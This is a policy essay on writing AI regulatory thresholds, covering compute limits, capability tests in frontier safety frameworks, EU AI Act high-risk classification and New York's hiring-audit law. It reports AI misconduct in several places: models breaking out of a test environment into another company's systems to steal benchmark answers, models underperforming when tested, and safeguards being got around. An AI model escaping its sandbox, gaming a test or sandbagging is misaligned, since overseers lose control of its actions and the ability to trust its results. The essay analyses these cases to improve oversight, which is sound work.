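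A threshold tied to the largest model keeps the workload steady, at about 15 new models a year. But a developer may not know where the threshold is, since rivals don't announce their training runs in advance. Erben and colleagues also worry that leading companies could time their disclosures to move it. Suppose the largest model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, 5 × 10²⁵. If one company then releases a model that took 5 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁶, and a rival's new model of 2 × 10²⁶ falls below it, although the release did nothing to make that model safer.

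An authority can reduce the uncertainty by calculating the threshold from notified models and fixing it for a set period. Kumar and Manning describe a version with three-month periods. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year and publishing the likely range in advance, because training runs take two to six months. The rule should also say that a model is subject to the threshold in force when its training starts.

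The rival's model is harder to deal with, because a relative threshold assumes that a model becomes less dangerous when a better one appears. This may be true if the better model helps people defend themselves, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do, but it won't hold for every danger. An authority could still use both kinds of threshold, with a relative one to choose which models get the most intensive review and a lower, fixed one for notification and basic testing.

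### Nvidia's redesigned chips

American export controls on AI chips show how a company responds when a threshold measures the wrong property. In October 2022, the US government began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful chips to China. The rule applied to chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

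Nvidia's A100 chip scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400. It later made a similar version of its next chip, the H100, and called it the H800. Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800 without a licence.

Slower connections do make it harder to train a model across thousands of chips, but not hard enough to achieve the rule's purpose. Erben and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which became the base for its reasoning models, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s.

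In October 2023 the government dropped connection speed from the test and relied on the processing score. It also added a measure of performance density, which divides the score by the chip's area. Without it, a buyer could have replaced one large chip with several small ones, each below the limit. A lower tier began at a score of 2,400 for chips above a certain density, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368.

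The H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing power, so it was much weaker for training. But Nvidia gave it faster memory than the H100, and memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model is answering requests. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed. A few months later the government began granting licences.

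The first rule failed because a chip had to reach both limits, so Nvidia could lower whichever property its customers would miss least. SB 1047 likewise covered a model only if it exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. A drafter who wants to use a second property can let either one trigger the rule, or choose two properties that are both expensive to reduce.

The score the government used to control chips such as the H20 mattered most for training, while computation at the time of use was becoming more important. A training compute threshold has the same limitation. The AI Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators as well as change the number. An authority that can change only the number would have to wait for new legislation to add other measures.

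## Writing a capability threshold

A regulator could also set a capability threshold, which assigns a tier by a model's demonstrated abilities, such as breaking into well-protected computers. This measures the danger more directly than a count of training operations does, and a more efficient training method doesn't get a model under it. But the result depends much more on how it is measured. The two common ways of estimating training compute differ by a factor of about 1.4, while two reasonable tests of hacking skill scored the same OpenAI model at 80% and zero.

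### From a described ability to a duty

For its "high-impact capabilities", the EU AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones and names no particular dangerous skill.

AI companies' own safety frameworks do name the skills. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical level. For computer attacks, they are roughly:

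| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has promised |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Secure the model, guard against misuse before release, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

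Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests with pass marks chosen in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for longer tests by experts. It then judges whether the model has crossed the capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The pass marks inform the final decision but don't determine it. Company leaders make that decision, and a board committee oversees it.

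These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one and follow it. The company still writes the threshold, tests the model and judges the result, but the state can penalise it for breaking its own rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. By comparison, the six-week delay in the earlier example of a frontier developer cost about €115 million.

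Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, as saying that this creates "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky also said he didn't believe the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

### Which tests count

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 with a system card, a developer's published report on a model's safety tests. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three hacking benchmarks. In one, the model solves competition puzzles. In another, it has to find and exploit flaws in web applications. In the third, Cyber Range, it has to carry out whole attacks on a simulated network. A model has to do well on all three before OpenAI will consider it High, because past attacks that caused severe harm needed all three of the skills they test.

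A human attacker could supply a skill that the model lacks, so this requirement may be too strict. It also makes the classification depend on the model's weakest result, much as the first chip rule let Nvidia reduce whichever property its customers would miss least. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, stayed below High because it wasn't consistent enough. It scored 87% on the web test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, and its successor scored 90%. With 34 tasks and three attempts at each, the difference is about three attempts. The newer model also did much better on Cyber Range, so those three attempts may not have affected its classification. But a test this small can't support a pass mark between 87% and 90%.

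Adding harder tasks to a test can lower a model's score even though the model hasn't changed. Four of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios were new. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of the 11 older ones (73%) but none of the new ones, so its overall score was 53%. OpenAI had a good reason to add them, since old tests become too easy as models improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex still passed 12 of the 15. But if the tasks get harder and the pass mark stays at the same percentage, the threshold has risen. A drafter can require the developer to run an older model on both sets of tasks and adjust the pass mark to match.

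The zero came from Irregular, a security company outside OpenAI, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex on a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. The model solved none of them. A developer looking for a low result could have adopted that benchmark and ignored Cyber Range, and the choice would have been hard to call dishonest.

Scores can also be too high, because answers to public benchmarks end up in training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected this kind of contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra still far outperformed the previous model. A developer should have to produce a clean score like this before it can dismiss a high one as contaminated.

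### How hard the testers try

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers didn't bring it out. Trying to bring out an ability through prompts, tools and further training is called elicitation. OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI also treats any result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. Models can underperform when tested, too, so a low score doesn't establish the limit of a model's abilities.

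Refusals alone can change a score substantially. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 42 of the other 70 correctly. It scores 42% if refusals count as failures and 72% if they count as successes. OpenAI uses the second method when it decides on a level, so that refusals can't hide an ability. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or deliberately limited its answer 30% of the time, which OpenAI says explains the apparent dip in its published score.

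The number of attempts a test allows also affects the result. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will nearly always fail a test that allows one attempt, but it will pass 56% of the time if the test allows 16 attempts and needs only one success, as Cyber Range does. Allowing one attempt may be fair if a failed attack would alert the victim, but many attackers can try again.

The time allowed for a test also matters. Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted it when it gave up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis, which a one-hour test would have missed.

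A rule can make all this a minimum by requiring testers to use a version of the model without refusals, the strongest settings, tools at least as good as customers get, and a stated number of attempts and hours. If the developer plans to publish the model's parameters, testers should also train it further, since anyone could do so after publication. The authority needs the power to update the list. Alongside each score, the developer should publish how much effort it spent on the test, because 20% after ten minutes is a very different result from 20% after a week.

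### Which version, and under what label

The version of a model that customers get is often the wrong one to test for capability. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around Astra's safety training, the model refused 91.5% of disallowed requests for help with hacking, so capability tests on that version would mostly measure refusals. OpenAI's published capability results came from a less restricted version meant for vetted security workers.

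A developer can also avoid or delay publishing results by how it labels a release. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model wasn't a frontier model. The Preparedness Framework, dated the next day, covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release, but gives o1 and o3 as examples instead of defining the term. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

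OpenAI's position has some merit, since testing a weaker model may add little if the company has already tested a stronger one. But outsiders then have to trust the company's judgment of which model is weaker, and a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at one dangerous task. A two-page comparison with the last fully tested model would take very little work and would let outsiders check that judgment.

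Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" in March 2025 and published the model card, its equivalent of a system card, some weeks later. Google said the card would come when the model left the experimental stage. But people were already using the model before the card came out, and the "experimental" label did not limit what they could do with it.

In a newer case, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode on 12 February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, Google first answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher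 infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. That is the accuser's inference, and Google may have tested more than it published. But a jump from 31% to 85% should require a published retest, whichever model the mode runs on.

Model names are a poor trigger for a testing duty. Erben and colleagues point out that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. A drafter can avoid relying on that distinction by tying the duty to who can use the model and how well it performs. The developer would have to publish test results before anyone outside the company could use the model, whether it was called experimental, a preview or a mode. It would also have to retest the model after its scores on a fixed set of benchmarks rose by a stated amount, after adding powerful new tools, and at least every few months.

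Tests at release come too late for the Critical level, where the danger begins during development. OpenAI now accepts this for the later stages of training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

### When nobody can tell which side a model is on

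OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for computer attacks as a precaution, without definite evidence that it was. The model had passed the warning tests, so the company couldn't rule out that it was High. The dispute was about a second condition.

At High, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in large-scale internal use. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by not putting them in place. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when hacking skill came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work for long periods without human direction), which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports both positions.

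The text partly supports each side. The list of safeguards has no condition about autonomy, but the phrase "in conjunction with" appears next to the list, in the description of the risk that those safeguards address. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release, but OpenAI clarified it in the system card on release day.

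OpenAI's handling of the evidence is harder to defend than its reading of the text. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It was also uncertain about the model's hacking ability, and there it assumed the worst. It didn't do the same for autonomy, which let it avoid a set of safeguards. OpenAI was already monitoring its internal use of the model, but acknowledged that this monitoring wouldn't have met the framework's standard.

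California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When Nolan returned to the allegation in July, the article mentioned no ruling.

A larger dispute arose that month after two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, broke out of a locked test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a hacking test. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several people who thought the models had reached Critical. OpenAI didn't say whether they had, but said it was conducting a review. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that a plain reading pointed to Critical but saw room for argument. One definition of Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the models had used the most severe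 kind. The other has no such phrase, though people could still argue over whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target or whether the strategy was new.

OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it had assessed Sol at High. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the breach didn't trigger SB 53. OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily.

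The same August statement shows OpenAI resolving doubt the other way. It couldn't rule out that Astra, which wasn't involved in the breach, was Critical, so it tightened its controls before it knew for certain. On 1 September, after experts had watched the model break into a hardened browser and operating system, OpenAI confirmed that it was Critical. Two days later the company released it as GPT-6 Astra, with added protections described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

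A law could make that response compulsory by treating an unresolved case as above the threshold. The duty has to apply to every condition in the threshold, or a developer will be cautious about the first and optimistic about the second. It also needs a trigger. Nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, so without a trigger every model would count as dangerous. OpenAI's practice suggests a workable one. Once a model passes the warning tests, the developer has to apply the safeguards unless stronger evidence shows that the model can't do the dangerous thing. If no good test exists for one of the conditions, the developer can't use that condition to avoid the safeguards.

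### Who can move the line

A company that writes its own threshold can also change it. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, saying the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm. It also reserved the right to reduce its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise overall risk.

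OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way, eleven days after the first finding about Astra. By then the company knew far more about such models than it had in 2025, which is a good reason to revise. But it also had a model at the threshold and a commercial interest in where the threshold was set. The people who assess the models can change too. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

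Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Its chief scientist said the company couldn't keep one-sided promises while competitors were "blazing ahead".

It can even be unclear which document the law enforces. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it, which Gallagher calls much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the California and EU rules, but it kept its Preparedness Framework, parts of which go beyond the law. Definitions of severe harm also differ, since the Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while SB 53 counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as catastrophic.

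The statute itself should therefore describe the dangerous abilities, even if it leaves the tests to technical guidance. A company could make its own framework stricter at any time, but would have to publish its reasons and give notice before loosening it. As with a changed compute threshold, the looser version would apply only to models whose training started afterwards, so nobody could change the threshold to exempt a model that had just reached it.

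### Margins and outside testers

Gallagher describes a threshold based on a single number. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. MASK measures behaviour rather than capability, but a numerical threshold works the same way for both.

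A single score of 49% shows why a threshold needs a margin, though it doesn't prove that the developer gamed the test. Suppose a model's true rate is 52%, the limit is 50% and the test has 1,000 questions. Chance alone will bring the score to 50% or lower about one time in ten. If the developer can run the test five times on fresh questions and report the best result, it will pass about 42% of the time. With a pass mark of 47%, the same five runs would produce a pass less than 1% of the time. The developer should also have to report every run.

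The width of the margin depends on how sure the authority wants to be, and current rules rarely specify that. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance for OpenAI's safeguards. Levy and Perl (2026) make the same criticism of AI law in general in *Bounding the Black Box*. They contrast it with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They propose that an authority set an acceptable probability of failure before anyone tests the system.

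Fixing the number first is a good idea for capability thresholds too, because nobody can then choose it to suit the result. The testing method that Levy and Perl recommend carries over less well, because it measures how often random disturbances make a system fail. They note that it doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and a person trying to misuse a model will search for the rare prompt that works.

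Outside testers can reduce the developer's discretion. They need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the developer's best tools, enough computing time and the right to publish a disagreement. They also need access early enough for a bad result to delay the release. Even short access can be useful. The UK's AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to find a general way around the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards it was testing.

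### Delay and false alarms

Treating a model as dangerous when its capabilities are in doubt can delay training and raise computing costs. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. The Hugging Face breach prompted much of this, so the threshold does not account for all of it.

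Safeguards also burden users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that they would also stop some agencies and businesses from repairing their own systems. When the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex was tested on a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24% of the answers it flagged were ones it was meant to catch. The share could be higher or lower in ordinary use.

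A drafter can compare these costs with the harm that caution might prevent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a doubtful model is above the threshold and, if it is, a 5% chance that releasing it without safeguards leads to a disaster. If the safeguards would prevent the disaster but cause a six-week delay costing €115 million, they are worthwhile when the disaster would cost more than €23 billion. On these invented probabilities, the safeguards are easily worth their cost for harm on the scale in OpenAI's framework, but not for a $1 billion incident, where SB 53's definition begins.

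A developer making the same calculation for itself would get a different answer, because it bears the whole cost of the delay but only part of the harm from a disaster. This is the main reason to put the duty in law. Quicker tests would make caution easier to justify. If better evidence could settle the question in two weeks instead of six, the delay would cost about €38 million, and caution would be worthwhile for disasters a third as large.

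## Writing a use-based tier

Capability thresholds suit dangers that come from what a model makes possible, such as computer attacks, but other harms depend on what people use the model for. The same language model can write a birthday poem or decide which job applicants get an interview, and only the second can deprive someone of a livelihood. A use-based tier attaches duties to particular uses. The drafter has to describe those uses, and the seller is usually the first to decide whether its product fits the description.

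The EU AI Act has a detailed use-based tier. It puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, which uses the system in its work. If a software company sells a hiring tool to a supermarket chain, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

One route to high-risk status is through product safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that both falls under the EU laws listed in Annex I (such as those on medical devices or lifts) and needs an outside body's assessment.

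The other route is a list of uses in Annex III. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Only the uses listed within each area count, so most software in a school or an office falls outside the tier.

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt its own system from the Annex III list, though not from the product route. The system must be intended for at least one of these:

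- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as polishing a text
- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without changing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
- preparing for an assessment, for instance by looking up the relevant law

None of these exceptions apply to a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work.

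The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, set out how the Commission reads these rules. The guidelines won't bind anyone, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to Secure Privacy's *eu ai act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. It had apparently not adopted one by early December.

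On the Commission's reading, a provider that meets one of the four conditions doesn't also have to show that its system is safe, so some risk may remain. The Commission compensates by reading the conditions narrowly and requiring that the system have no material influence on the decision. An exemption frees both the provider and its customers from the high-risk duties. The provider only has to write down its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database.

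### One hiring tool, two descriptions

Suppose a company's software reads CVs and stores each applicant's education, jobs and skills in a database. It can also score each applicant against a job description. The company could advertise it with "Turns a pile of CVs into a searchable database" or with "Finds your five best candidates".

| Step in the test | "Searchable database" | "Five best candidates" |
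|---|---|---|
| Is it part of an Annex I product? | No | No |
| Does it have an Annex III use? | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment |
| Does it meet one of the four conditions? | Yes, it only organises information | No, it evaluates applicants |
| Does it profile people? | No | Yes |
| Result | Exempt, but registered | High-risk |

Examples in the draft support both results. The European Commission exempts a system that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. It classes a tool as high-risk if it ranks the "top 5 candidates", even if recruiters can overrule the ranking.

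If the company removes the score and sells only the database, the risk falls along with the tier. But it could keep the score and use it to sort the database by "relevance". Suppose 400 people apply and the recruiter reads the first 40 entries. The other 360 lose their chance because of the score, as they would if the company openly advertised the ranking. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the technical documentation, so an authority that reads the documentation as well as the brochure should be able to find the score.

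A database without scores is harder to classify. A recruiter might search it for accountants with five years' experience and get 30 names. The Commission treats a very similar tool as high-risk. Recruiters enter years of experience, skills or education, and the tool searches CV databases and websites and returns a shortlist. The Commission doesn't explain how this differs from searching the exempt database. A drafter could draw the line more clearly by asking whether the software's output determines which applications go unread.

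The company's third option is to sell the matching software to jobseekers. The Commission excludes a tool from the recruitment category if it ranks vacancies for a candidate and only the candidate sees the results. The calculations may be the same, but a jobseeker can ignore a low ranking and apply anyway, so the product's new description reflects a real difference in risk.

### How the Commission would treat four escapes

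Suppose the company keeps advertising "Finds your five best candidates", but adds a line to its terms of service forbidding customers to use the software for recruitment. The European Commission considers such a line insufficient if the product's presentation, examples or market positioning promote the forbidden use. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. But a provider that removes hiring from every page can still stay outside the tier, even if it expects some customers to use the product for hiring, because the Act treats such "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as outside the intended purpose.

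Adding a human reviewer doesn't help the company much either. Under the Commission's reading of Annex III, unlike under the American rules for clinical decision support, a reviewer alone can't change the software's class, because the software's purpose stays the same. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the software's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. For example, the Commission describes a background-check tool that labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. Staff formally review the results, but they may drop a "high-risk" applicant before anyone opens the file, so the Commission treats the tool as high-risk.

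This rule also covers tools whose reviewers are careful. That seems acceptable, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Careful review is part of complying with the duties, so there is little reason to accept it as a substitute for them. The rule doesn't settle the argument that Yew and colleagues imagined, in which a firm claims that software with a person at the end isn't an "AI system" at all. The Commission addresses that definition in separate guidelines.

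The company could also split its product into a CV reader, a program that scores answers to an online test, and an interview scheduler. The reader and the scheduler would each be exempt on their own. The European Commission would treat modules as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that work together. A module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into the decision. The scheduler would probably stay exempt, but the reader would be high-risk, like the scoring program, if it supplied the data for the scores. This approach works well when one company sells all the modules. If an employer buys them from three companies and connects them itself, it is less clear who the provider is.

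Finally, the company could stop mentioning hiring and sell a general-purpose assistant for "any task". If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. It considers this especially likely where the system can do the task and people can be expected to use it that way. So an AI tutor relabelled as a general-purpose system, another of Yew and colleagues' examples, would remain high-risk.

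A court might not accept this reading. The Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and a company that doesn't mention policing or exam marking hasn't obviously specified either. The Commission can answer that "any task" is a statement of purpose, and that a company that willingly sells to recruiters should expect them to use the product for recruiting.

Even if the reading survives, a careful provider can use disclaimers, as makers of medical software do, to exclude all eight areas in every document. *V* in the earlier inequality is then the business lost from customers who obey the exclusion. That loss may be small if recruiters ignore the exclusion.

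### When the customer becomes the provider

If a supermarket chain ignores the exclusion and ranks applicants with a general-purpose chatbot, the duties may pass to the chain. Under Article 25, a company becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these rules, which may clarify whether typing a prompt is enough to change a system's intended purpose.

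The chain would then need information that only the chatbot's developer has. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 lists what the original provider must supply in this situation: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also makes breaches subject to fines. But the duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

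The same exclusion can therefore keep the developer out of the tier and free it from helping a customer that falls into it. There is a fair argument for this, since a developer can't support every customer that breaks its terms. But it leaves the duties with the company least able to carry them out. A drafter could keep the exemption for burdensome help, such as access for testing, and still require the developer to hand over its list of known failures, which takes little effort because the list already exists.

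### What the 2026 amendments changed

The July regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which decides many cases on the product route. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The old text didn't define a safety function, but under the new one a component has one only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer qualify.

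The provider's purpose settles only part of the question, which limits how far relabelling can help it escape the tier. Suppose a lift maker uses AI to send empty cars to busy floors. This is a convenience, not a safety function, but the software would still be a safety component if a fault in it could move a car while its doors were open. Under the regulation, that danger expressly overrides the exclusion for convenience. An authority can examine what happens when a component fails without knowing what its maker intended.

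Some products left the route in other ways. AI in machinery will mostly follow separate rules under the EU's machinery law. The Commission must supplement that law with equivalent requirements by August 2028. A product that needs an outside assessment only because of radio interference, with no effect on health or safety, no longer meets the condition for the high-risk class.

The postponed high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, and the Commission's own delay in publishing guidelines helped their case, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

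The deferral does more than give companies extra time, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring tool to a private employer on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. An identical tool launched two days later has to comply from the start.

This is a notch in time. If firms respond to it, launches of Annex III systems will probably bunch in the autumn of 2027, and companies will probably describe later updates as minor. Frequent software updates will end some of the exemptions, but the meaning of "significant" is unclear, so providers can argue that their changes don't qualify. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, and a drafter could set a similar deadline for all systems.

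A provider that exempts its own system must still register it in the EU database, but no longer has to include a short summary of its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. The public can see the system's purpose and which exception the provider claimed, and an authority can ask for the full assessment. Dropping the summary saves the provider very little work, because it has to write the assessment anyway, and makes weak claims harder for outsiders to spot.

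The database also omits any system that its provider describes as having no listed use. This is a more complete escape than admitting a listed use and claiming an exception, because a provider that claims an exception still registers the system.

### A ban that covers foreseeable results

The same regulation added a ban that applies however the provider describes its system. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Breaking the ban carries the Act's top penalty, as Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

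A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended for such material. It also breaks the ban if the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct reported misuse. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material.

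If an image generator's terms forbid sexual pictures of real people, but anyone can make one by uploading a photograph and typing a sentence, the terms wouldn't protect the provider. The provider would have to clean its training data, train the model to refuse, filter the outputs or take other measures that work. Under the regulation, whether these measures are adequate depends on the state of the art and on how the system is released, since a company that publishes a model's parameters can't withdraw every copy. For a hiring tool, by contrast, a consistent exclusion of that use can be enough, even if the software ranks applicants when asked.

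The foreseeability test rewards changes that lower the risk, but the regulation doesn't say how often an outcome must recur to be reproducible, or how often a filter may fail. Guidelines may help. The Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026).

It would also be much harder to apply to hiring. A filter can often recognise a sexual image, although it can't detect whether the person consented. But a request to compare two people's careers might come from a recruiter, a biographer or one of the two people. Nearly every Annex III use of a capable language model is also foreseeable. If foreseeability alone decided the tier, every such model would be high-risk in several areas, and the tier would no longer distinguish between them.

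### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves the user of a system to decide whether the law applies. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools independently audited for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs the score and the interview equally can conclude that it has no duty under the law.

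In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily evade the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have used one in a way the law doesn't cover. The students may also have missed documents on badly organised websites. If only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 90% of those posted an audit. If 200 did, only 9% complied. Nobody outside the companies knows how many did, so Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit is consistent with both obeying and breaking the law.

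The published audits may overrepresent tools with good results. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb cutoff in American discrimination cases. The ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Tools in general may score this well, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

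A short declaration from every large employer would supply the missing number. Each would state whether it uses no automated tool, a covered one, or one it considers outside the law and, if so, why. The city could check the answers against local customer lists requested from the companies that sell hiring tools. The EU could fill the gap in its database the same way, by requiring a declaration from any provider that markets AI to employers, schools or banks.

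### Stated, foreseeable and observed use

A drafter can base the tier on the provider's stated purpose for a system, its foreseeable uses, or its actual uses. For a general-purpose model, each test needs different evidence.

| Test | Evidence needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Terms, advertisements, sales presentations, examples, technical documents | The provider can exclude a use without preventing it |
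| Foreseeable use | Tests of whether ordinary requests produce the result, and of how often safeguards fail | Almost every use of a capable model is foreseeable |
| Observed use | Usage records, customer surveys, declarations by deployers | The evidence arrives after people have been affected |

Assigning a tier by stated purpose works best for products with one function, as with medical software. For a general-purpose model, the authority should at least see what sales staff show to customers in each industry, because a company can rule out use in hiring on its website and still demonstrate that use to a personnel department.

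A test of foreseeable use could work like the study in which Weissman and colleagues told models not to diagnose. An evaluator might give a chatbot 20 invented CVs, ask it to rank them in 100 differently worded requests, and count how often it complies. If it complied 95 times, the result would be reproducible by any sensible standard. The evaluator should also count how often the safeguards block harmless requests, because a filter that rejected every CV would stop jobseekers from improving their own, a use the Commission leaves outside the tier.

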